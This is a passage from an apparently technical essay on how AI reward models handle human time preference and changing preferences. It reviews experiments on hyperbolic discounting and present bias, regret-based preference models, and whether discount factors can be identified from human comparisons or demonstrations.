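Fading older judgements means more data is needed. Son and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of judgements, so halving it takes sixteen times as many judgements. Comparable methods that assume a fixed reward need four times as many to halve their bound.

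Much of the older data may still be good. Someone who starts to prefer short answers still wants them to be true, and a method that gives less weight to all old data has to relearn both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets more selectively. It chooses among responses from 21 language models and receives the user's rating of the one it picked. A small network predicts ratings and tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features. When a prediction misses by more than the running average of its errors for that user, the system raises its uncertainty about the features involved and leaves the rest unchanged. It then tries more varied responses until its predictions recover. A user whose ratings are always erratic has a high average error, so the system is less likely to treat an ordinary slip as a change of taste.

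On ratings from 1,500 real users, with simulated changes in their preferences, the method scored 4.0 points higher than always picking the response with the best predicted rating. It beat the best competing neural method by 2.5 points, and methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the response with the best predicted rating.

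A method for tracking changing preferences needs feedback after the agent has acted. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this with a user who switches from one option to another on an unknown date. Over 1,000 rounds, if every date is equally likely, an agent without feedback can do no better than switch halfway, which makes it wrong about 250 times on average, whereas an agent that learns the right answer from its first error is wrong once. Real feedback is rarely that clear, but this shows why a reward model that is fitted once and then frozen cannot track changing preferences, however much data went into it.

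Another approach avoids retraining altogether. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to read a few of a person's choices and infer her reward from them on the spot. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version cannot do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and they add response times to fix it. People tend to decide faster when they care more. In a standard model of decision-making, the difference in reward between two options is

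$$r_1 - r_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]},$$

where z is +1 if she picks option 1 and −1 if she picks option 0, and t is the time she takes. In data from 42 people choosing between gambles over food, adding response times raised accuracy on new people from 63% to 71% when the model saw 16 of their choices. Sun and colleagues tested people whom the model had not met, rather than the same people at a later date, so its use against drift is still a conjecture. Response times may also be misleading for long transcripts, where a slow answer can mean careful reading.

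None of these experiments let the agent cause the drift, which is the case where quick adaptation could do harm. The better a method tracks Bob's preferences, the sooner the system will serve the preferences he has as a believer. Son and colleagues acknowledge that using their method means choosing among the objectives in the table, since it treats present preferences as the most important.

Developers could inform that choice by recording the date of every judgement and collecting some judgements from similar people who don't use the agent. If standards shift equally in both groups, the agent is probably not the cause, and following the shift is less risky. If they shift only among the agent's users, developers should find out how the agent changed those users' minds before training on their new preferences.

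## Do experiments show hyperbolic preferences or mistakes?

When an evaluator answers differently in spring and autumn, her standards may have changed, or she may discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Behavioural economists often explain changes of mind the second way, based on decades of laboratory choices, but researchers now disagree about whether those choices reveal preferences at all. The dispute matters to anyone who fits a discount function to human judgements, because a reward model should reproduce evaluators' preferences, not their arithmetic errors.

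### Measuring a discount rate

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how large a later prize would have to be to be as attractive as $15 today. Collins reports in *24 Exponential discounting anomalies* that the median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. These imply discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63% a year. Someone with a constant rate who wanted $30 after three months would have asked for $240 after one year and $61,440 after three. Collins adds that, across published studies, the discount factor is no longer related to the horizon once studies with horizons of a year or less are excluded, so the change is concentrated in the first year.

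Most later experiments give people a list of choices, typically between $50 in a year and a smaller amount today, which starts at $48 and falls by $2 per row to $2. The row at which a person switches to the delayed payment shows roughly what the delayed $50 is worth to her today. In another method, the convex time budget, people divide a sum between two dates and earn interest on whatever they leave for the later one.

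Both methods usually pay in money, although theories of discounting are about enjoyment. Ericson and Laibson trace this problem to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should be indifferent between £100 now and £105 in a year. She can exchange one for the other, so her choice depends on the interest rate, not her patience. Real people demand far more than the interest rate for waiting, and Ericson and Laibson list the reason as an open question.

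### Asking the same people twice

Thaler's subjects answered on a single day. Their answers conflict with stationarity, but unless we assume time invariance, they do not show that anyone would later change her mind. Halevy tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whom he could find again because they had to attend weekly tutorials.

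Each student first chose between $100 that day and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. She then made the same choices with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, she chose again between $100 that day and a larger sum the following week. These are the March, advance and May questions from Priya's example, and each gives a switching point, the smallest later payment for which the student would wait. We can tell which properties her choices have by checking which of the three points match.

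A coin toss decided whether students' early or late answers about weeks four and five would count. This may have given students a reason to repeat their early answers, since identical answers would remove the risk in the toss. They would then have looked consistent even if their preferences had changed. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment in which students knew only that there would be another part five weeks later, and only their final choices counted. After he removed people who dropped out or gave answers that made no sense, 117 students remained in the first experiment and 59 in the second.

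| Properties that the student's choices had | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

The rows add up to 56% stationary, 45% time invariant, and 48% time consistent in the first group, and 58%, 47%, and 42% in the second. The lists moved in steps of a dollar, so one could reasonably treat switching points a dollar apart as equal. Counted that way, 60% of the first group and 56% of the second were time consistent.

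A textbook hyperbolic discounter shows the same pattern of impatience on every date and is always most impatient about the present, so she belongs in the third row. In the first experiment, three of the 12 students in that row leaned towards the present, as did five of the six in the second. Only eight of the 176 students across both experiments therefore fit the textbook description.

The single-day test was a poor predictor of what people did later. In the first experiment, 15 of the 51 students who violated stationarity kept their advance choices when the time came, while 25 of the 66 who passed the test changed theirs. Of the 51 violators, 29 were *more* patient about today than about the following month, the opposite of what hyperbolic preferences predict.

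Some of this must be noise. A student with settled preferences who wavers by two dollars is recorded as having at least one violation, and this wavering also weakens the link between one violation and another. True hyperbolic discounters may therefore be more common than eight in 176. But noise can't explain why the students as a group grew more impatient. At the start of the first experiment they wanted $103.68 on average to wait a week for $100, and four weeks later they wanted $104.92. Halevy suspects that many were short of cash. Of the 25 who refused every offer to wait on at least one of the two lists with immediate payment, only four gave matching answers on both dates. He also suggests that some students did not trust the experimenter at first, which would make them prefer money today without making them inconsistent.

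In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart repeated the test with 240 people in rural Nigeria, who divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and one month away, or between two and three months away. The setting and method were very different from Halevy's, but the results were similar. About 37% of people satisfied all three properties. About 44% were time inconsistent, but only 24% violated both time consistency and stationarity, and only 10% violated both in favour of the present.

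The survey data also support the cash explanation. Among people with little access to credit who had lost more than 80% of their financial wealth between the two rounds, 47% became more impatient than they had planned without having violated stationarity earlier. Among everyone else, the share was 18%. An evaluator whose deadline has moved up might behave the same way, and a hyperbolic curve fitted to her earlier answers would not predict the change.

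### Discounting without delay

Even the single-day pattern may not reflect a preference. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) offered people recruited online the usual choices between earlier and later money, and also a version with no delay. Instead of "$50 in 12 months", this version offered "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4% and the experimenters immediately paid whatever was left. The correct value is $50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.64 however impatient the person is, and any other valuation loses money.

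People still valued these payments hyperbolically. They undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. With real delays, measured annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve shrinkings, or 86% as much.

A simple error produces this shape. For example, someone who finds the calculation hard might move every answer a quarter of the way towards 50%.

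| Times shrunk | Correct share left | Her answer | Annual discount rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 84.5% | 87% |
| 12 | 61% | 58.5% | 42% |
| 84 | 3% | 15% | 24% |

The correct annual rate is 39% in every row. Her answers vary too little with the number of steps, so she looks very impatient over one step and rather patient over 84.

When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to the choices without delay, they recovered the true δ of 0.96 but also estimated a β of 0.85. A researcher who mistook these choices for ones about ordinary delayed payments would have reported a clear present bias. An agent trained with that β would choose 100 points now over 120 points one step later, because it would value the later reward at 0.85 × 0.96 × 120 ≈ 98 points. The correct value is 0.96 × 120 ≈ 115 points.

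To see whether the same errors drive choices about real delays, Enke and colleagues gave 500 people both tasks. Valuations of matching items, such as "$40 in 6 months" and "$40 shrunk 6 times", had a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for the number of steps. If people had done the shrinking correctly, they would all have given the same answer to each shrinking item, so there would have been no correlation. The correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation, but Enke and colleagues note that it is similar to the correlation between people's results on the same impatience test taken months apart. Part of it could come from habits unrelated to discounting, such as switching near the middle of any list, but those would still be errors rather than preferences.

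They also asked 645 other people, after each choice about delayed money, how sure they were that it reflected what they really wanted. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and when they saw the same list twice, they answered differently 60% of the time. Among decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, impatience fell with delay only a tenth as fast as among the rest. Results were similar when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers. Impatience fell faster with delay when the experimenters set a time limit and wrote $40 as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", or wrote the dates as similar arithmetic.

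A related test compares how much people discount a whole delay with how much they discount each half. Suppose someone finds $80 today as good as $100 in six months, and $80 in six months as good as $100 in twelve. She should then find about $64 today as good as $100 in twelve months, whatever the shape of her discount function. People typically discount the whole period less than their answers about the halves imply. Enke and colleagues found this pattern only among people who doubted their choices, and found it equally in the version without delay.

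Even after these tests, people do seem to treat the present as special, but much less than the shape of the curve suggests. If a researcher delays both payments equally, the gap between them stays the same. A person who responds too weakly to the length of the gap therefore makes the same error in both questions, and any difference between her answers must have another cause. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments back by four to six months, annual impatience fell by three to four percentage points. In the version without delay it rose by about four points, so errors of calculation cannot explain the fall. Because all the questions came in one session, the results show a failure of stationarity but not whether anyone would have changed her mind later.

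### A patient person with a blurred view

Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, build on a model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people have no time preference but cannot imagine the future clearly. Suppose the true values of rewards vary around zero with variance $\sigma_u^2$. A person imagines a reward *t* weeks away and gets an impression *s* of its value, with an error whose variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. By Bayes' rule her best estimate is

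$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 t}\,s = \frac{s}{1+kt}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, but here *k* measures how quickly the error in her estimates of rewards grows with delay. If the variance of the error grows each week by a tenth of the variance of the rewards, she gives a reward ten weeks away half the weight of an immediate one.

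Gershman and Bhui add that people think more carefully when more money is at stake, which would explain why they are more patient about large sums. In data from 1,382 people, those who had to justify their answers were also more patient, especially about small sums. In Gershman and Bhui's reanalysis of choices by 1,284 people, their model fitted better than the standard ones. But in a new experiment with 221 people, a conventional hyperbolic model with extra terms for reward size fitted best.

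If an evaluator discounts a repair because she can't foresee its value well, an agent that forecasts better than she does has no reason to copy her discount. But people made much the same errors when valuing "$50 shrunk 12 times", which doesn't require imagining the future. Enke and colleagues therefore think the errors come from combining several pieces of information into one value, whether or not time is one of them.

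### Effort and food instead of money

If present bias concerns enjoyment, experiments should look for it with work, food and other things that people experience at a particular moment. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had people divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. People gave roughly half the work to the earlier date in advance, but cut this to about 45% on the day. Their choices about money were much more consistent.

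Averages over many studies also show less present bias for money than for other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish striking results. They estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards such as real consumption. In the β-δ model, the first delay therefore reduces the value of money by an extra 6% and the value of other rewards by an extra 25%.

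*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found present bias on average, with modest over-reporting of that bias. The type of reward explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor, although correcting for selective reporting weakened this result. The estimates for money also depended on how soon the "immediate" payment arrived, a possibility raised earlier in *How Soon Is Now?* by Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela. Many experimenters had slightly delayed even the earliest payment to make early and late payments equally convenient, and the delay may have removed the temptation they were trying to measure.

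The difference between money and other rewards is probably real, but the size of β is much less certain. Averaging 86 studies reduces sampling error but doesn't correct an assumption that many of them share. Halevy's narrower objections to the effort study are that people made their first choices in a laboratory and their later ones online, and that the two sets of choices had unequal chances of counting. When Augenblick and colleagues made the chances equal in a replication, people's revisions were statistically significant only at high interest rates.

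### Why a change of mind may not be a reversal

In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. A week later they gave everyone an unexpected chance to choose again, and only about 20% took the healthy snack. Almost everyone who switched went from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one, which looks like a clear case of temptation.

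Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no inconsistency at all could have produced these numbers. Suppose that on any given day each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfed, in which case she prefers the healthy snack by 5 points. Otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1 point. If she doesn't yet know how she will feel, the healthy snack is the better choice in advance, because

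$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2 > 0.$$

Suppose 38% of people don't know and 62% do. All of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, or about 50% of people. On the day, everyone knows, and 20% choose it. Everyone who switches moves away from the healthy snack, even though nobody has changed her standards or lost her self-control.

Their main theorem shows that the problem extends to choices along a single scale, such as how much work to do today, where a person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they lie from it on either side. If researchers know the complete ranking she has in advance and how often she has each possible ranking later, the data refute time consistency only if she prefers some option x to another option y in advance and later prefers y to x *every time*.

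For two options the proof is short. Suppose she prefers x in advance but later prefers x only with probability *p*, and prefers y by 1 point the rest of the time. If her occasional preference for x is worth M points, choosing x in advance is rational whenever

$$pM > 1 - p.$$

Choices reveal which option she prefers but not by how much, so we can suppose that M is large enough. With *p* = 0.2, any M above 4 is enough, and the snack example uses 5. This explanation fails only when *p* is zero. The proof is more complicated with more options, but it also relies on our being free to choose how strong her preferences are. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with the kind of revisions that their theorem requires.

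Numerical estimates of β are just as vulnerable. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who plans to split her work equally between two days, then does 45% of it on the first day on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The usual assumptions put β at 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly work becomes tiresome. Other assumptions about when she learns how busy she will be, and how her busyness on one day relates to her busyness on the next, fit the same data perfectly and give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, where a value above 1 means that she favours the future.

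How much people revise their plans on one occasion only weakly predicts how much they do so on another, which suggests that such surprises are large enough to matter. If the revisions came mostly from impatience, which is a stable trait, people who revised their plans once should do so again. In a study of food choices, the correlation between people's shifts towards unhealthy food on two occasions was 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences explained between 4% and 11% of the variation. In the effort data of Augenblick and colleagues, they explained at most 2%.

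Strack and Taubinsky do not dismiss present bias, because they think it unlikely to be a coincidence that most published reversals go towards immediate pleasure when new information could push people either way. A story about overfed people can explain one experiment, but similar stories become strained when they have to explain dozens of experiments that all lean the same way. The direction of the reversals is therefore some evidence of present bias, even though the estimates of β deserve little trust.

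They also describe an experiment that would settle the matter. People put a price on their preferences in money they will receive much later, so that nothing they learn in the meantime changes what the money is worth to them. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 for the healthy snack with probability 0.2, and $1 for the unhealthy one with probability 0.8. Her average price for the healthy snack is then $0.20. If she were consistent, it would equal her advance price of $1. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used a design of this kind in 2019, asking people how much work they would do for pay that arrived later.

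### Paying to remove one's own options

Someone who expects to follow her plan gains nothing by committing to it, so people who pay to commit themselves presumably expect to want something different later. Halevy cites field studies in which 35% of workers accepted pay schemes that committed them to their plans, and 11% of smokers took up savings accounts that committed them to quitting. In a study of savings in the Philippines, 28% of people gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions, and those who did were more likely to open an account that restricted withdrawals.

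Yet Ericson and Laibson observe that markets offer few pure commitments and that people usually pay very little for them, even in experiments designed to measure the demand. Demand can be low even when conflicts are common, because a naïve person sees no need for commitment and a sophisticated one may want to stay flexible in case something unexpected happens. High demand isn't conclusive either, since some people sign up by mistake, as Strack and Taubinsky point out. In the effort study, people who wanted commitment did have lower estimated values of β, so the measure captures a real difference between individuals, though only a small part of it.

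People can want commitment for reasons other than discounting. In temptation models, which Ericson and Laibson also review, a person wants the same thing at every date but finds it unpleasant to resist a donut in front of her. She would pay to keep donuts out of the house, even though she has no disagreement with her later self for an agent to resolve. For this reason, Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased", which already implies a mistake.

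### What carries over to evaluators

None of these experiments asked people to rate an AI's work. A paid evaluator comparing two transcripts neither receives the finished repair nor waits for it, so her choice is closer to one about money, where present bias is slight, than to one about snacks. A user waiting for an agent gives up her own time, as participants did in the effort experiments. The evaluator would probably show little present bias and the user more, but this is a guess based on experiments with other kinds of rewards.

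The findings about complexity probably carry over best to evaluators, because they depend on how hard the judgement is, not on the stakes. An evaluator choosing between a better report after 90 minutes and an adequate one after 20 has to weigh quality against delay, and is likely to respond too weakly to the difference in delay. Evaluators' answers could then fit a hyperbola closely even if they would all endorse a constant discount rate on reflection.

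A developer could check by running the no-delay version of the experiment. She would tell evaluators that a repair loses 4% of its value every hour, state what each of two repairs is worth at the start, and ask which will be worth more on delivery. These questions have correct answers, so if evaluators' errors follow the same curve as their ordinary judgements about delay, the developer should not build that curve into the reward. She could also postpone both deliveries by the same number of days, leaving the gap between them unchanged, and ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later.

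If an evaluator then changes her mind, the developer still has to find out what she has learned since. It would help to separate impatience from new information if the developer asked her how much more one option is worth to her than the other, the quick patch or the thorough repair, in credit that she can spend only next year. One changed answer would be weak evidence of impatience, but an average shift in favour of the quick patch as delivery approaches would be hard to explain without it.

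The experiments do not show that people discount at a constant rate. Enke and colleagues show that people with exponential preferences *could* produce hyperbolic data, but not that people have such preferences. The measured rates also do not support the discount factors that engineers use. Thaler's steepest figure, 277% a year, comes to about 0.03% an hour. A hyperbola that passes through the same answer, 1/(1+4t) with *t* in years, falls by about 0.05% in the first hour. But an agent with γ = 0.95 per turn discounts a reward ten turns away by 40%, and ten turns may take only a few minutes.

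Present bias is the only laboratory finding that could matter within a task that short, because a β of 0.75 cuts a reward's value by a quarter as soon as the reward no longer counts as immediate. Ericson and Laibson list another open question, which is whether that happens after a minute, an hour or a day.

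## What human feedback can reveal about time preference

If experiments leave evaluators' discount functions so uncertain, a developer might turn to the comparisons she already has for training the reward model. These can reveal the discount factor only if it is *identifiable* from comparisons, meaning that an unlimited number of them would determine its value. If it isn't, collecting more comparisons won't help, and an engineer will set the agent's γ regardless of what evaluators think about delay.

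### What a comparison measures

What a comparison reveals depends on what the evaluator was judging. Under the usual partial-return model, she adds up the rewards inside each clip and ignores everything before and after. Knox and colleagues propose that she judges decisions instead. Let V*(s) be the best return achievable from situation s, and Q*(s,a) the best return achievable after taking action a there. The gap between them is what the action cost compared with the best one available, and the *regret* of a clip σ is the total of these gaps:

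$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then uses regrets in place of totals, with the lower regret more likely to win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

If nothing is random and there is no discount, most terms cancel, and the regret is V* at the start of the clip, minus the clip's total reward, minus V* at the end.

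In the main example, a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Suppose both start five steps from the destination, where the optimal value V* is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

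The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision, so it has positive regret. The evaluator who marked down an untested script that happened to work was judging by regret.

To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

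The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%, so neither is good at predicting single answers. With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal agents, but the regret model did so more often when there were few comparisons. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without them, its agents did worse than an agent acting at random.

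The study shows that people look beyond the end of a clip. It can't show how they discount, because the workers had learned the rewards beforehand and nobody had to wait for anything. If evaluators generally look beyond the end of a clip, their answers about even a one-second clip reflect their view of everything that follows, discounted at their own rate.

### Comparisons of single steps

Discounting shrinks every reward in a clip except the first. A one-step clip has only a first reward, so the discount factor γ doesn't affect how likely an evaluator is to prefer one such clip to another. Knox and colleagues conclude that comparisons of one-step clips, the usual case for language models, carry no information about γ.

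But γ still affects what the agent should do. Suppose the fitted reward gives 6 points for handing over a quick patch and 1 point for starting a repair that will earn 8 on the next turn. The repair is better if 1 + 8γ > 6, or γ > 0.625. The comparisons equally support an agent that always patches and one that always repairs.

Longer clips carry some information about γ, but very little if they last only seconds. An evaluator who discounted by 1% a minute would weight the end of a two-second clip just 0.03% less than its start.

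In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that chatbot developers commonly train each reply as though the conversation ended there. Across a whole conversation this amounts to setting γ = 0, and they find no stated justification for doing so. They offer an interpretation under which this choice is harmless. If evaluators judge by regret, the fitted score of a reply is an *advantage*, Q* − V*, rather than a reward. The advantage is the negative of the regret and already includes the evaluator's view of later turns, so the agent only has to pick the reply with the highest score. The highest advantage available in any situation is zero. An agent that treats advantages as rewards therefore gets zero future value if it acts optimally, and γ makes no difference to the best policy.

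This means the training method still works, but it doesn't tell the developer how patient the evaluator is. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies even when γ is unknown, but the comparisons need not identify γ itself. If the evaluator's advantages are used as rewards, every one-step regret stays the same under any discount factor, so the evaluator's answers fit all discount factors equally well. The discount factor in Pitis's "optimizing MDP" is equally free to vary. The developer learns what the evaluator wants the agent to do in the environment where she gave the feedback. In a new environment where a good result takes twice as long, the right action may depend on her patience, which the old answers don't reveal.

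### A hidden charge for time

An undiscounted reward model can still represent impatience by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward at every step. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal this penalty because it lowers both clips' totals by the same amount and cancels out, just as a constant added to all of a chatbot's scores would.

The best policy may still change completely. The delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its destination. If 2 is added to every reward on the way, it earns 1 point per step, so it should stay on the road forever. Both reward functions fit the comparisons perfectly. When every episode has the same length, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains the same amount. This may be one reason researchers often make tasks a fixed length.

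Knox and colleagues (2023) remedy this by letting some clips run past the end of the task, with zero reward for every step after the end. Suppose one agent finishes in three steps and then sits idle for two, while another works for all five. Adding a constant c to the reward for every working step adds 3c to the first clip's total and 5c to the second's, so the evaluator's choice provides evidence about c. For a coding agent, the developer would show a run that finished early beside one that was still going, and make clear that nothing more happens in the first.

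Without such clips, the fitting procedure alone determines the constant. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, agents that treated learned advantages as rewards performed differently from agents that chose the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, the highest total an agent could earn by going round a loop back to its starting point correctly predicted which agent did better. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up the scores will never aim to finish, and if it is negative, the agent always will. An error in a few scores can thus make an agent look very patient or very hasty, even though the evaluators expressed neither preference.

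### Learning from what people do

Developers can also learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Skalse and Abate examine the most favourable case, in which the learner has unlimited observations and knows exactly how the demonstrator discounts, how random her choices are and whether she is resolute, naïve or sophisticated. Call her discount function d₁, and suppose the agent will later act on the same rewards with discount function d₂. They prove two results for tasks that are certain to end:

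- Unless d₁ and d₂ agree at every delay that can occur, there is some environment in which her behaviour leaves the agent's correct policy undetermined.
- If d₁ and d₂ differ in how much they discount the first step of delay, this happens in every environment where actions have any influence on which situation comes next.

In both cases, whatever her true reward is, some other reward produces the same demonstrations but calls for the agent to follow a different policy. The hyperbolic gym-goer and an agent with γ = 0.5 both discount the first step by half, so the second result doesn't apply to this pair. The first one does, because at a delay of two steps her weight is 1/3 and the agent's is 1/4.

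An example adapted from *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two authors, shows where the ambiguity comes from. Two programmers, Mei and Tom, both discount at 0.9 per step. Each can release a program untested, or test it first and release it one step later.

| | Mei | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for releasing untested | 5 | 5 |
| Reward for testing | −1 | 89 |
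| Reward for releasing after a test | 10 | −90 |
| Value of testing, then releasing, at γ = 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| The same at γ = 0.95 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Mei dislikes testing and enjoys a sound release, while Tom loves testing and dreads the release. At γ = 0.9 they behave identically, even in how often they slip, so an observer could never tell them apart, however much behavior they saw. Yet an agent working for them at γ = 0.95 should test for Mei and skip the test for Tom. Tom's rewards are Mei's with 100 points taken from the release and 90 added to the test. These changes cancel out at γ = 0.9, because the delay makes 100 points at the release worth 90 at the test, but they don't cancel out at any other discount factor.

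*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner that assumes the wrong discount rate, γ, can't be sure of finding the right policy, however close its γ is to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small mistake about γ can also lead to a large mistake about the reward. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones, with most pairs near 0.5. For any mistake about γ, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Skalse and Abate call this surprising, since practitioners tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

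These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.90 and the agent's is 0.91, the reward of someone who behaves like Mei but wants the agent to skip the test would have to change by more than 310 points between testing and releasing. Hardly anyone feels that way about testing. If the learner assumes that every reward lies between −20 and 20, the same mistake about γ distorts the value of testing by less than a quarter of a point, which is too little to erase its lead of about three points. Sensible limits on the reward can therefore make small mistakes about γ harmless, as long as the true reward lies within those limits. They offer much less protection to a learner that assumes a γ of 0.99 when the true γ is 0.5.

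### Variation that narrows the possibilities

An evaluator's impatience can help a learner that models it correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and random error. A learner that knew the kind and strength of each person's departure then tried to infer that person's reward. In small random environments, seven of the eight departures had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person.

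In one of the paper's examples, a driver may or may not like speed. If she plans far ahead, she merges and stays in her lane either way. If she is short-sighted, she starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her behaviour shows what she wants. But when the learner treated a biased person as rational apart from random slips, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if its estimate of the bias's strength was only roughly right.

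This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the learner in the random environments had only 64 possible reward functions to choose from, and none belonged to someone like Tom. It is also weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting than it may appear, because the simulated hyperbolic discounters reduced a future reward according to how large it was rather than how long they had to wait, so they did not use the function 1/(1+kt). The simulations do support modelling impatience explicitly when there is good evidence of its form.

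Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showing that observing the same person in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a manager cancels the release but lets the programmers run the test anyway. Tom runs it for 89 points and Mei goes home, so we can tell them apart after one afternoon, which we couldn't do from years of their ordinary work.

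Economists have used similar variation to estimate the discount factor itself. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, in standard models of step-by-step choice, behaviour alone doesn't determine the discount factor. It can do so if researchers find something that changes what a choice leads to later without changing how rewarding it is now. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord worked out further conditions of this kind in 2020. If people choose with Bradley-Terry randomness, the log-odds that a user picks a repair over a patch are

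$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \Delta u + \gamma\,\Delta V,$$

where Δu is the repair's advantage today and ΔV its advantage from the next period on. Imagine that one group of users has software that their company will shut down next month, while another group's software will run for years. If waiting for a repair is equally tedious for both, Δu is the same, and any difference in their choices comes from γΔV. Should ΔV be 2 points higher in the second group and the log-odds 1.8 higher, γ is 0.9.

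The method needs an estimate of ΔV, which economists get from people's later choices and some further assumptions. It also fails if the groups differ today, for instance because the team losing its software is busy moving to a new system. But companies that run coding agents may already have suitable records, since shutdown dates, contract renewals and release schedules all change the future value of work done now.

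### Changing the question

Developers can also change how evaluators judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. With about 40 people per group, this clearly moved choices towards whichever measure people saw. But it works only if the developer already knows the reward, which she is trying to learn.

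The second was training. Ten people per group learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised choosing by it, and each group's choices moved towards the model it had learned. When people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning new rules tired people out. Even so, untrained people's choices in the new game were closer to the regret model than the partial-return group's choices were to the partial-return model.

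The third and easiest way was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgement by regret, but did not significantly increase it. With nine people per group, these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

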